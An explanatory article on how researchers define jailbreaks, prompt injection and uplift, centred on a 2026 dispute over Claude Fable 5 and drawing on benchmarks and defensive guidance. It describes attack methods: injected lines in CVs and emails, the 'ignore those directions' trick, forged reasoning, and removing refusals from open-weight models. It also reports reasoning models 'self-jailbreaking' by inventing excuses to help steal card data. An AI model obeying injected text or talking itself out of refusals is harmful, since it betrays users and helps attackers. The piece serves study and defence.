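# How security researchers define jailbreaks, prompt injection and uplift for language models

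## Background: safeguards, attackers and the people who define the terms

Language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Security researchers, AI developers and governments use the terms jailbreak, prompt injection and uplift to discuss attacks on these models and attacks carried out with their help. Roughly, a jailbreak gets past a model's safeguards, a prompt injection slips instructions into what a model reads, and uplift is what a model adds to an attacker's abilities. On June 12, 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from two models made by Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after learning of what officials took to be a jailbreak of Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no quick way to check nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, and Fable 5 did not return until July 1. Katie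 Moussouris, a specialist in vulnerability disclosure who had read the research behind the order, wrote in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the research showed only ordinary defensive work and no bypass of the safeguards.

This dispute and others like it involve three questions: what counts as a jailbreak, a prompt injection or uplift; who disagrees about that, and why; and how to check a claim that a model can hack, or has done so. The answers depend on how a language model takes in text, what developers build around it, and a vocabulary that security specialists had partly settled long before chatbots existed.

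### One stream of text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It predicts the next token in a sequence, adds it to the sequence and predicts again. Anything meant to shape the answer has to be in that sequence: the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the conversation so far, and any web page, email or file that the application has fetched. Labels show where each part begins and who supplied it, but the labels are tokens too.

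*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's application that tells a language model to score whether a CV meets a job's requirements, then pastes in the CV. A candidate could hide a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The recruiter wants the model to assess that line as part of the CV, but nothing in how the model works stops it from following the line as an instruction. Databases once had a similar weakness, which programmers fixed by sending commands and data separately, so that nothing a visitor types into a form can run as a command. A language model has no such separation because, as David C writes, "there is only ever 'next token'".

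Model developers respond by training models to rank the sources of their instructions. OpenAI puts system messages (which can carry its safety policies) first, then the developer who builds an application on the model, then the user, and last the output of tools such as web search. If a developer tells the model to tutor maths without giving away answers, and a student asks for just the answer, the model should keep tutoring. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes training a small model, GPT-5 Mini, on conversations in which a less trusted message contradicts a more trusted one, and rewarding it for obeying the more trusted one. On the public TensorTrust test, in the version where user messages conflict with developer messages, the model's score rose from 0.76 to 0.91. On an internal test of conflicts between system and developer messages, it stayed at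 0.86. This training makes models more likely to follow the ranking but doesn't guarantee that they will, and an attacker who can keep retrying can succeed even if the model fails only occasionally.

### The layers of safeguards

A safeguard is anything a developer adds to stop a model from giving help the developer does not want it to give. Developers use several together and expect each to fail some of the time, a strategy called defence in depth.

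In refusal training, the developer changes the model itself by rewarding it for declining certain requests until it declines similar ones without being told to. The developer usually bases this training on a written policy. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates hard rules, which no user or developer can override, from defaults, which they can. A user who asks for an insulting "roast" and a user who talks the model into helping with a bomb both get it to do something it would not have done unasked, but the first has only changed a default, while the second has got past a hard rule and so defeated a safeguard.

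Classifiers are smaller AI systems that read the requests sent to a model or its answers, or in some designs monitor its internal activity, and block what they classify as dangerous. A classifier learns the line between harmful and harmless from examples, so it only approximates that line. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, treats this as a basic property of machine learning. Anthropic allows for the error by blocking some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls these blocked requests the safety margin, and it made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than in any earlier launch.

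Access rules determine who may use which model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and offered Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. The last safeguard is monitoring, in which the developer searches stored conversations for signs of misuse after the model has answered. Anthropic began keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days for this purpose, and defended the change in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Monitoring cannot prevent the first successful attack, but it can stop a campaign early and help the developer see what to block next.

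The layers' effectiveness varies from month to month. In January 2026, according to CNAS, Anthropic reported more than 1,700 hours of attempts on its defences without a universal jailbreak, meaning one technique that unblocks a wide range of forbidden requests. In April the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. The results can't be used to rank the companies, because a stronger method of attack had appeared in between. They do show why "someone got past the safeguards" is not very informative by itself. A prompt may get past refusal training but still face a classifier, or get past the classifier but reach only the safety margin, where answers are probably harmless.

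### The security vocabulary

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which has handled reports of software flaws for decades, uses "vulnerability" for conditions or behaviours that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy" (*Vulnerability*). For example, a public library's website might show each member a page of current loans and check that visitors have logged in, but not whose page they are opening. Any member could then read a neighbour's loans. The missing check is a vulnerability even if the library never wrote down that loans are private, because the policy can be implicit.

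An exploit makes use of the flaw. In this example, it would be a program that collects every member's loans. A proof of concept is a minimal demonstration that the flaw is real, such as the finder opening the page of one friend who has agreed to it. The two terms can overlap. CERT/CC defines an exploit as software that uses a vulnerability to achieve some effect, and it counts a bare demonstration as an effect, so a proof of concept written as code is already an exploit by that definition. Other people reserve "exploit" for a working attack. When a model has produced a few lines showing that a flaw is real, the choice of term can therefore make the same output sound like a test or a weapon.

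The software's maker then issues a patch, a corrected version with the check in place. Hundreds of libraries may run the same software, so they need a common name for the flaw. They use its CVE number, which CVE Program's *Terminology* defines as a unique identifier for a specific vulnerability. The same glossary marks the word "CVE" on its own as ambiguous. A copy of the product can contain the flaw without being open to attack. For example, a library that has switched off its loans page still runs the faulty code but doesn't expose it to attackers.

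A threat model describes who might attack, what they can access and what they want. The library's threat model might describe a curious member with a valid card and a web browser who wants to know what the neighbours read. A thief with a librarian's password requires a different threat model and different defences. A trust boundary is the point where a system must start checking what it receives instead of trusting it. In the library, it lies between one member's login and everybody else's records. In the recruiter's application, it lies between the recruiter's instructions and a stranger's CV, but both are in the same sequence of tokens, and the model does not reliably enforce the boundary.

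Organisations pay people to look for such failures. In a penetration test, the library hires specialists to break into agreed systems and report how they did it. A red team imitates a particular adversary and pursues a goal, such as copying the membership list, by any route its contract allows. AI developers use "red-teaming" more loosely, for any organised attempt to make a model misbehave. In a capture-the-flag exercise, players practise on a system that the organisers have built with flaws, where they can reach a hidden piece of text, the flag, only by breaking in.

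Most of these skills and tools are dual use, meaning they are useful to both attackers and defenders. An auditor and a snoop could run the same program against the library's website. They differ in who they are and what authorisation they have, a distinction Anthropic draws for penetration testing and similar work. A language model can seldom verify authorisation, so whoever sets its safeguards has to decide what to allow largely by the kind of request.

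Even *vulnerability*, the oldest of these words, has no single official meaning. The glossary of the US standards agency NIST lists more than fifteen definitions of it, drawn from different government publications. One covers only mistakes in computer software, while another reads, in full, "The inability to withstand adversity."

### Who uses the terms, and for what

Defenders and vulnerability coordinators decide what to fix. CERT/CC divides their work among a finder, a reporter, a vendor who maintains the product, a deployer who must install the patch, and a coordinator who helps the others act together. People in these roles need a definition that identifies something that can be fixed and someone to fix it. Moussouris, who helped write the international standards for disclosure, rejected the word "bypass" in June for this reason. The reported behaviour consisted of fixing code and testing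 the fix, and she thought no developer could remove it without making the model worse at defence. After the relaunch she complained, in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, that the new safeguards were flagging this kind of work. Anthropic had conceded that they would flag harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

Red-teamers try to break safeguards, and they consider a safeguard to have failed if it can be broken even once. AI Village, a group that has run public red-teaming events at the hacker conference DEF CON, drew on that experience to make a policy argument in *On Fable and Export Controls*. It called susceptibility to jailbreaks a fundamental limitation of language models and argued that no government could consistently apply a standard of perfect resistance. On this view, the existence of a jailbreak is almost to be expected, and only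 its consequences are newsworthy.

Developers decide what to block and what to release, so they need categories that a classifier can apply to millions of requests from strangers. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. It prohibits work such as building ransomware, which helps attackers far more than defenders. It also blocks "high-risk dual use", including penetration testing and exploit development, until it can better restrict access to users it knows are legitimate. It allows some "low-risk dual use" and blocks much of the rest as a safety margin, and it tries not to block benign work such as debugging. Searching for vulnerabilities counts as low risk if other widely available models could also find the flaw and high risk if they would miss it, so a request's category can change when a competitor releases a better model.

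To decide when to intervene, governments need to know how dangerous a jailbreak is, as well as whether something counts as one. CNAS proposes a standing process in which US agencies take in reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them, test them against other companies' models, judge their severity and respond accordingly. Such a process would answer questions raised in a letter to the Commerce Department about the June order, published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), about whether the worrying capability was unique to one model and whether officials had evaluated all models against the same standard.

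People in the same group can hold different opinions, and security professionals disagree among themselves. For years they argued about the term "responsible disclosure" of software flaws. Vendors thought it irresponsible to publish a flaw before a patch existed, while the people who found flaws thought it irresponsible to leave them unpatched. CERT/CC and many others now use the term "coordinated disclosure" because calling one practice "responsible" implies that the alternatives are irresponsible.

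The argument over prompt injection is similar. In December 2025 the testing firm Pen Test Partners published what it called four security issues in the chatbot of the train operator Eurostar. The blogger mldangelo replied that a vulnerability must cross a security boundary and have a demonstrated impact. According to the blogger, most of the findings were expected behaviour for a language model or chances to harden the system, and one was a minor web bug.

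A few weeks earlier, two friends in the field had disagreed about whether prompt injection is itself a vulnerability. Joseph Thacker (2025), in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability*, argued that in about 95% of cases the injection only delivers the attack, and that the real flaw is what the application lets the model do next, such as send email without asking. Thacker earns money from bug bounties, the rewards companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, and had seen companies dismiss separate bugs as duplicates because each report contained the words "prompt injection". Daniel Miessler (2025), in *Is Prompt Injection a Vulnerability?*, answered that a model's inability to tell instructions from data is a vulnerability whether or not anyone can patch it, and that engineers who treat it as background risk will stop looking for designs that avoid it. Miessler agreed, however, that bounty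 programmes should demand a specific attack and impact, since their job is to fix acute problems. A company's security engineers, he argued, have to account for the risk to the whole system.

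## What counts as a jailbreak

MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks, defines a jailbreak in *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* as "user-provided input intended to circumvent safety constraints to elicit otherwise restricted behaviors". Few people in the field would object to this definition, but it leaves open who sets the restrictions, how harmful the behaviour must be, and whether the input has to work more than once. People who answer these questions differently can disagree about whether the same conversation contains a jailbreak.

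### What a definition has to settle

A jailbreak breaks a rule, usually one set by the model's developer. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) uses the word for attacks that try to extract answers that violate the developer's policies. By that definition, getting the same answer may require a jailbreak with one company's model but not with another's, and nobody can jailbreak a model whose developer forbids nothing.

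A benchmark that compares companies needs one rule for all of them, so *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) judges every model by a shared standard of harm, which a working group from many organisations wrote for ordinary safety tests. None of the definitions discussed here relies on the law, which would be a poor standard because a developer may block lawful uses. Anthropic, for example, blocks Claude Fable 5 from helping with a penetration test, which is lawful when the owner consents. For Anthropic, being "overtly criminal" is only one of several reasons to prohibit a use.

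Definitions also differ on what the model has to produce. Maple and colleagues could not always reproduce the success rates in published papers on jailbreaks, partly because researchers had defined success differently. Some count any response that does not explicitly refuse, some require a substantive attempt to answer, and some require an answer that achieves the harmful aim. Suppose a user asks a model to write ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and the model doesn't refuse but only writes a page about the importance of encryption. That counts as a success under the loosest definition but not under the strictest. When Anthropic rates how serious a jailbreak is, it also considers whether the output takes an attacker further than existing tools would. If it doesn't, Anthropic records the finding as only informational.

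Whether a technique counts as a jailbreak can also depend on how often and how widely it works. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a prompt can work once and then fail nine times. One success is enough to show that a safeguard can fail, but an attacker planning a long operation needs something that works reliably on many requests, which is what people usually mean by "universal". *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, calls a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber.

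CNAS calls a jailbreak universal when the same added text draws prohibited answers to many different requests, "even in potentially unrelated domains". A technique that works on nearly every cyber request but in no other domain is universal by FAR.AI's test, but CNAS would rank it below one that works in several domains. The difference affects how many jailbreaks count as universal, because those that FAR.AI found by random search tended to work in only one domain.

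### The formal definition

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of research on jailbreaks, write the definition out in symbols:

- M_a is the aligned model, meaning one whose developer has trained it to follow safety policies. It takes in a prompt and returns a response.
- P_harm is a harmful prompt that M_a would normally refuse.
- T is a transformation that turns one prompt into another. The attacker uses it to make the jailbreak prompt, P_j = T(P_harm).
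- R_t is the model's response to the jailbreak prompt, so R_t = M_a(P_j).
- Judge takes a response and a prompt and returns true or false.

The jailbreak succeeds if Judge(R_t, P_harm) = true.

In the ransomware example, P_harm is a request for a working program, which M_a refuses. The attacker rewrites the request as P_j, which might not contain the word "ransomware", and M_a responds with R_t. The judge then compares R_t with P_harm. It returns true if R_t is a working program and false if R_t is a short history of ransomware. The judge does not receive P_j, because its wording may no longer show what the attacker wanted.

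Xu and colleagues specify that Judge should return true if the response fulfils the malicious intent of the original prompt, but their formula does not include a way to decide that. Two people can accept the formula and still disagree about borderline cases, because each can supply their own judge. A red-teamer's judge might return true for anything the safeguards should have stopped, while a defender's might return true only for answers that would help a criminal.

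P_harm also involves a hidden decision, because the prompt must be both harmful and normally refused, and real safeguards do not refuse exactly the harmful prompts. The UK AI Security Institute found that models sometimes answered malicious requests without a jailbreak. Anthropic's safety margin also blocks requests that are probably harmless. Someone who rewords one of those requests and gets an answer has bypassed a safeguard, but the formula does not apply because the original prompt was not harmful. By Anthropic's account, the June case is of this kind. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the company said the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws.

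The transformation T is equally open-ended, and test results depend heavily on which transformations a tester tries. In *aiXamine* (2026), a suite of automated tests, Google's Gemini 3 scored 94.90 and 96.15 out of 100 for resisting two collections of attacks, but only 20.00 against an adaptive one. Claude 4.5 scored at least 96 on all three.

### The resilience gap

MLCommons turns the definition into a measurement. Testers send a model a harmful request as it stands, transform it with a known jailbreak, send it again, and judge both answers by the same standard. The result is the resilience gap:

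RG = NVR_baseline − NVR_attack

The non-violating response rate (NVR) is the share of answers that do not violate the standard. NVR_baseline is the rate for plain requests, and NVR_attack is the rate for transformed ones.

For version 1.0, Maple and colleagues tested eight open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) with 264 requests, 24 from each of 11 categories of harm. The models gave unsafe answers to 11.08% of the plain requests and 18.65% of the transformed ones. The non-violating rates were 88.92% and 81.35%, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. Without the subtraction, all 18.65% would be attributed to the attacks, even though the models also answered many plain requests unsafely.

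The standard scores each answer from 0 to 2 on two scales. *Legitimization* measures whether the answer presents the harmful behaviour as acceptable, and *enablement* measures whether it gives information that helps someone carry it out. In nine of the 11 categories, a 2 on either scale makes the answer a violation. An answer that explains how to commit a crime is a violation even if it also condemns the crime. Endorsing the crime without explaining how to commit it is also a violation, although a judge looking for useful help would call that answer a failed jailbreak.

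The average hides large differences between categories and models. Under attack, the unsafe rate rose from 1.56% to 16.67% for violent crime but fell from 20.31% to 17.67% for sexual content. It rose by an average of about 21 points for the three smaller models, but fell for three of the five larger ones (Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6). Maple and colleagues cannot yet tell whether those three recognised the jailbreaks and refused, failed to understand the transformed requests, or gave answers that the automated judge could not interpret. Even a model that recognises jailbreaks may be reacting to how a prompt looks rather than to the request itself.

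MLCommons ran an earlier version of the benchmark on 39 text models and found an average fall of 19.81 points. The two versions used different models, requests, attacks and judges, so the smaller figure is not evidence that models have improved.

The automated judge is also a large source of error. On answers that people had labelled, it marked 16.4% of the violating ones as safe and 37.9% of the safe ones as violating. Those error rates cannot hold for the main test, because they would produce an unsafe rate of at least 37.9%, and the judge reported 18.65%. The labelled answers were presumably harder to judge than typical ones, so the size of the error in the published gap is unknown.

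People also found the task difficult. Nine reviewers labelled the same 40 answers and agreed closely on the final verdict (0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement), but they agreed much less on the reasons (0.54 for legitimization and 0.63 for enablement).

### Where people draw the line

Red-teamers tend to count as a jailbreak any output that the safeguards should have stopped. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) defines a jailbreak as "any technique that gets past these safeguards". Shortly after Fable 5's release, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" it, according to SecurityWeek. Anthropic answered that it had found no evidence of anyone bypassing its strongest safeguards to get genuinely dangerous content, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*. Both claims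 could be true, since a prompt that gets past refusal training may not get past the classifiers.

Some defenders want to reserve the word "jailbreak" for harmful output. In June, Katie Moussouris objected that the reported "bypass" of Fable 5 consisted of ordinary defensive work. Developers try to block whatever they count as a jailbreak, so applying the label to defensive work leads them to try to block that too. The difficulty with her position is that attackers can also ask a model to find flaws in a program they want to break into.

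Anthropic accepts the broad use of "jailbreak" and treats "bypass" as a synonym, but sorts jailbreaks by what they unblock. A minor jailbreak gets past the classifiers but reaches only the safety margin, or sometimes ambiguous territory, and never the behaviour that the classifiers exist to stop. An example is persuading Fable 5 to look for a flaw that many other models could find. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks a specific harmful behaviour, such as writing one working exploit. Anthropic typically rates these as low to moderate in severity because they are of limited use to an attacker. A universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, such as writing exploits and malware on demand. At the end of June, Anthropic considered all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by then to be minor.

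With this division, a developer can admit that someone got past a safeguard without admitting that anything dangerous came out. The division also makes the number of jailbreaks depend on how cautious the developer is. The wider margin for Fable 5 created more opportunities for minor jailbreaks. A developer with no margin would have no minor jailbreaks to report, but probably a greater number of serious ones. Outsiders also have trouble checking whether a jailbreak is minor or serious. Anthropic has published examples of what it means to allow and block, but its classifiers may have learned a different line.

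NIST's glossary of attacks on AI systems, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), defines a jailbreak as a direct prompting attack "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". "Direct" means that the attacker is the system's main user. Because the definition is based on intent, an attempt counts even if it fails. The output need not be harmful, since the glossary gives enabling misuse only as an example of a purpose.

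The UK AI Security Institute looks for answers that violate the developer's policy. The universal jailbreaks it reports also reliably extracted forbidden information that was about as accurate as what a similarly capable model without safeguards would have given. Accuracy matters because a model can comply with a strangely worded request and still answer it badly.

### Hard cases

The table applies four of these definitions to five awkward cases. Where a document does not discuss a case, the entry is inferred from the document's wording.

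| Case | Xu and colleagues | Vassilev and colleagues (NIST) | UK AI Security Institute | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user gets a model to reveal its system prompt | No, the request is not harmful | Has its own term, prompt extraction | Only if the company forbids it | Out of scope |
| A reworded request gets a harmless answer | No | Yes | Only if the answer violates policy | Minor, if the safety margin covered the request |
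| An authorised penetration tester gets blocked help | Probably | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Someone retrains an open-weight model to stop refusing | No, the attacker changes the model and not the prompt | Has its own term, fine-tuning circumvention | Discusses it separately | No, it is not a way of prompting |
| A model reasons its way out of refusing | No | No | No | No |

**A revealed system prompt.** The system prompt contains the instructions a model receives before the user's first message. Anthropic publishes its system prompts and does not try to stop Claude from revealing them. A leak would do more harm to a business whose system prompt contains confidential instructions. NIST lists prompt extraction among breaches of privacy, and its definition of a jailbreak could arguably cover it too, since an instruction to keep the prompt secret restricts the model's outputs.

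An attack that gets past a safeguard may still produce a harmless answer, either because the model responded uselessly to a harmful request or because the safeguard should never have blocked the request. NIST's definition counts both cases as jailbreaks, since it depends only on what the user was trying to do. Counting them helps the developer, who learns that the safeguard can be bypassed, but it misleads anyone who sees only the total and assumes that each jailbreak produced something dangerous.

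A penetration tester with a signed contract harms nobody by getting help that Fable 5 is supposed to withhold, but a criminal could use the same prompt to get the same help. The formal definition probably counts the tester's case as a jailbreak, because its judge compares the response with the request and cannot check the contract. This is uncertain because a request that mentions the contract may express no malicious intent. Calling the case a jailbreak is reasonable if the word means that the safeguard failed, but unfair if it implies that the user did something wrong.

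Xu and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot retrain the model, so that they can study failures that arise from the model's own behaviour. That assumption is unrealistic for open-weight models. According to the UK AI Security Institute, basic techniques can cheaply remove trained refusals, users can disable other safeguards such as monitoring models, and the developer cannot patch copies that it no longer hosts. A good score on a jailbreak test is therefore weak evidence about what a determined person could get from such a model. This applies to all eight models in the MLCommons test, which covered only attacks through prompts.

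Yong and Bach (2025) use the term **self-jailbreaking** for cases where a model asked to do something harmful comes up with the kind of excuse that an attacker would otherwise have to invent. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, they gave 313 plainly harmful requests, with no trick in the wording, to reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. One request asked for a strategy to steal customers' credit card details from a shop. A model recognised in its reasoning that this was a problem, but went on to help after supposing that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences. The request had not mentioned any such person.

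Self-jailbreaking appeared after developers gave the models extra training in subjects such as mathematics and code. The models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of the requests before that training and to between 60% and 95% after it. Self-jailbreaking accounted for roughly 20% to 60% of those answers. Another language model scored each answer's harm from 1 to 5, and Yong and Bach set the threshold at 2, so a higher threshold would have meant fewer answers counted as harmful. When asked directly, the models still classified 95% to 99% of the requests as unsafe. Adding as few as 50 examples of safety reasoning to one model's training raised its refusal rate above 95%.

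The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Research on Models Engaging in Genie-Like Behavior*, attributed the problem to training on "the average of humanity", which Schneier considers a duplicitous species. That might explain where the excuses come from, but not why harmful answers became so much more common after training in mathematics. Yong and Bach found signs inside one model that the extra training had made it more compliant in general, and that each excuse then led the model to represent the request as less harmful. When they strengthened the model's internal signal of harm, the model began to refuse again.

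A harmful answer is not a jailbreak under the formal definition if nobody transformed the prompt and the model does not normally refuse it. Such answers still matter for measurement, because a tester who counted only harmful answers under attack would blame the attacks for failures that happen without them. The resilience gap subtracts those failures.

### Whether developers can prevent every jailbreak

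Anthropic thinks it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks. A model that refused every request would be immune, but it wouldn't be useful. Anthropic compares jailbreaks to software flaws, which every program has, but adds that software flaws are generally easier to find and patch. CNAS agrees that every model is vulnerable in principle, but thinks developers can make attacks very difficult in practice. Neither offers a proof, so the evidence comes from attempts to break particular models.

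By December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it had tested, though the effort required had grown. The institute compared two models released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to jailbreak the earlier model with a publicly known method, and more than seven hours to jailbreak the later one with a new method.

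The results of 2026 are mixed. The testing that Anthropic reported in January, 198,000 attempts over 1,700 hours, produced some narrower jailbreaks but no universal one. According to CNAS's account of Anthropic's documentation, the UK AI Security Institute broke Fable 5's safeguards for single exchanges within hours, and within days extended the jailbreak to longer tasks that the model carries out as an agent. CNAS does not call that jailbreak universal, and Anthropic wrote on June 30 that nobody had yet found a universal one for Fable 5. Since the two organisations define "universal" differently, some of the apparent disagreement may be about how broad a jailbreak must be to count as universal.

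In July, FAR.AI tested four leading models with 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks and 500 designed by experts. Timm and colleagues found that 63 of the random jailbreaks and 385 of the expert ones were universal against xAI's Grok 4.5. Against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18 of the random ones and 231 of the expert ones were universal. They found none that were universal against Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They also estimated that an attacker using their tools would have to spend about $58 to find one universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 by random search, and about $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Finding one for either Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would probably cost more than $14,000, if one exists at all.

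Finding no jailbreak is much weaker evidence than finding one. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, although the UK AI Security Institute had found one within six hours in April. OpenAI may have improved the safeguards in between, but the tests also differed, since FAR.AI deliberately left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses. Anyone claiming that a model has resisted jailbreaks therefore needs to specify who tried, for how long, and with which kinds of attack.

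Greater capability alone doesn't seem to make models resistant to jailbreaks. The UK AI Security Institute compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks in a public competition, and found almost no relationship (capability accounted for about 10% of the variation in robustness). In its experience, the developer's effort in building and testing defences mattered most. The institute does not expect even strong safeguards to prevent all misuse, but it thinks they can delay when dangerous capabilities become cheap and widely available, which gives defenders time to prepare.

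## What counts as prompt injection, and how it differs from a jailbreak

In a typical jailbreak, the user is the attacker. Prompt injection also covers cases in which the user is the victim. Many people use the two terms interchangeably, and the standards documents that try to separate them disagree about the boundary.

### Where the term came from

In September 2022 Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, was instructed to translate a sentence into French. The sentence contained an instruction to ignore those directions and output a taunt instead. GPT-3 output the taunt, even when Goodside added a long warning that the text might contain tricks. The next day Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name "prompt injection", by analogy with SQL injection, an attack on databases.

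SQL is a language programs use to send commands to a database. Suppose a library's website has a search box for authors, and the program behind it inserts the visitor's text into a command that finds that author's books. If a visitor types a name followed by a second command, and nothing marks where the name ends, the database may run both commands, treating text that was meant to be data as an instruction. A parameterised query prevents this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately.

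Applications built on GPT-3 had the same structure. A developer wrote an instruction, pasted the user's text after it and sent both to the model as one string. Willison hoped that developers would eventually send instructions and data separately, as they do with databases, but added in April 2023 that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the models available then.

Three days after Willison's post, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work. Strangers exploited the same weakness to make it reveal its instructions, and one got it to threaten to overthrow the president if he did not support remote work.

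### The concatenation test

People soon began to say "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. Willison (2024) tried to correct this in a March post, which also appears in the series *Prompt injection* (Willison, 2025). He defined prompt injection as attacks on applications that join untrusted input with a trusted prompt written by the developer, and jailbreaking as attacks on the safety filters built into the model. He wrote that an attack is not prompt injection unless the application joins trusted and untrusted text.

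A month earlier, Schulhoff (2024) had described a similar change of mind in *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking*. Schulhoff had always thought of jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection, until an online exchange in which Goodside presented an attack that used invisible text. The jailbreaker Pliny questioned whether the attack was prompt injection, and Willison explained the difference between prompt injection and jailbreaking.

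For example, a manager asks an email assistant to summarise the morning's messages. The application joins the developer's instructions, the manager's request and the messages into one prompt. In one message, a salesperson has included an instruction for any AI system to list that message first and call it urgent, and the assistant does so.

The salesperson is the attacker, and the manager, who gets a misleading summary, is the victim. This is prompt injection because the attack breaks the trust boundary between the manager's request, which the assistant should obey, and the strangers' messages, which it should only summarise. It is not a jailbreak, because listing a message first is a normal thing for an assistant to do, so no safeguard against harmful content has failed.

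The possible harm depends on what the application can do. In Willison's example, an assistant that can search and send email receives a message telling it to forward the latest sales figures to a stranger. The same request would be normal from a manager, so a model trained only to refuse harmful requests might not refuse it.

The test works less well for ordinary chatbots. Most of them put a system prompt before the user's message, which combines trusted and untrusted text, so on a literal reading almost every jailbreak of a commercial chatbot would pass the test. Willison's definition avoids this only by requiring that the attack work because the two are combined, and a transcript doesn't always show whether it did.

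Willison acknowledged "a lot of overlap" between prompt injection and jailbreaking. Meta trained Llama 2 to refuse harmful requests even without a system prompt, so getting past that training is purely a jailbreak. But OpenAI put many of its restrictions on image generation in ChatGPT's system prompt, so a user who overrides them both injects instructions and defeats a safeguard.

### Direct and indirect injection

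In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the application's user, as with the Twitter bot. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts text somewhere the application will read it, such as a web page, a shared document or an email like the salesperson's.

Indirect injection also scales differently, because a single poisoned page can affect every user whose application retrieves it (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026, *The Promptware Kill Chain*). NIST (2025) divides the possible damage into three kinds. An injected instruction could make the manager's assistant stop working (a loss of availability), write false summaries (a loss of integrity) or send private messages to someone else (a loss of privacy).

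*From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on AI services, distinguishes direct from indirect prompt injection by the trust boundary each crosses inside the prompt. Direct injection crosses the boundary between developer and user, while indirect injection crosses the one between user and third-party content.

A prompt injection can happen by accident, without an attacker. In 2024 someone built a demonstration chatbot that searched the documentation of one of Willison's software tools before answering. When asked about the meaning of life, it replied as a witty gerbil, because the search had found release notes containing a sample prompt for making a model pretend to be one. Willison called this an accidental indirect prompt injection.

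### Why the SQL comparison misleads

David C, whose post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave the example of the hidden line in a CV, thinks comparing prompt injection to SQL injection has become dangerous, because many security professionals know SQL injection well and assume prompt injection will have the same kind of fix. SQL injection, which is nearly 30 years old, peaked around 2010, when websites had come to depend on databases but most had not yet protected them. It is now rare because parameterised queries remove the cause.

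Language models allow no such fix because they do not handle commands and data differently. Developers can mark which passages are data, try to detect attacks, or train a model to prioritize instructions, but David C regards all of these as attempts to add a distinction to a technology that lacks it. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated.

He suggests treating it as a confused deputy problem instead. A confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its authority on behalf of someone who has less. Suppose a library's printing service can open every member's records so that it can print receipts. A member who cannot open a neighbour's record asks the service to print it. If the service checks only its own permission to open the record, and not the member's, it prints the neighbour's loans.

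Programmers can fix the printing service by making it check who is asking. Like the printing service, the email assistant has access that others lack, since it can read and send the manager's mail and the salesperson cannot, but it cannot reliably tell whose instruction it is following. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. He advises designers to use ordinary software, which does not depend on the model's judgement, to limit what the assistant can do. One rule he cites is that a model should have only a party's privileges while reading that party's text. He adds that an application that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

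Brodt and colleagues reject the SQL comparison for another reason. They agree that both attacks happen because a system fails to separate instructions from input. But SQL injection mostly affects a database, while prompt injection can affect anything the application has access to, including email, cameras and payments. The same prompt injection may also work once and fail the next time.

These objections concern the remedy and the consequences, not Willison's definition. Like Willison, David C defines prompt injection as an attack that depends on a developer's instructions being combined with untrusted content. The analogy describes how the attack gets in, but is misleading when people use it to predict how to stop the attack.

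### Evidence from role confusion

Role tags are labels that mark who supplied each part of a prompt. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested whether models identify the source of a passage by its tag or its style.

Researchers sent harmful requests to six OpenAI models and added forged reasoning that imitated the style of the model's private reasoning and concluded that helping was allowed. The forgery was inside the user's message, so its tag correctly marked it as the user's text. A model that relied on tags would have treated it as an untrusted argument from the user.

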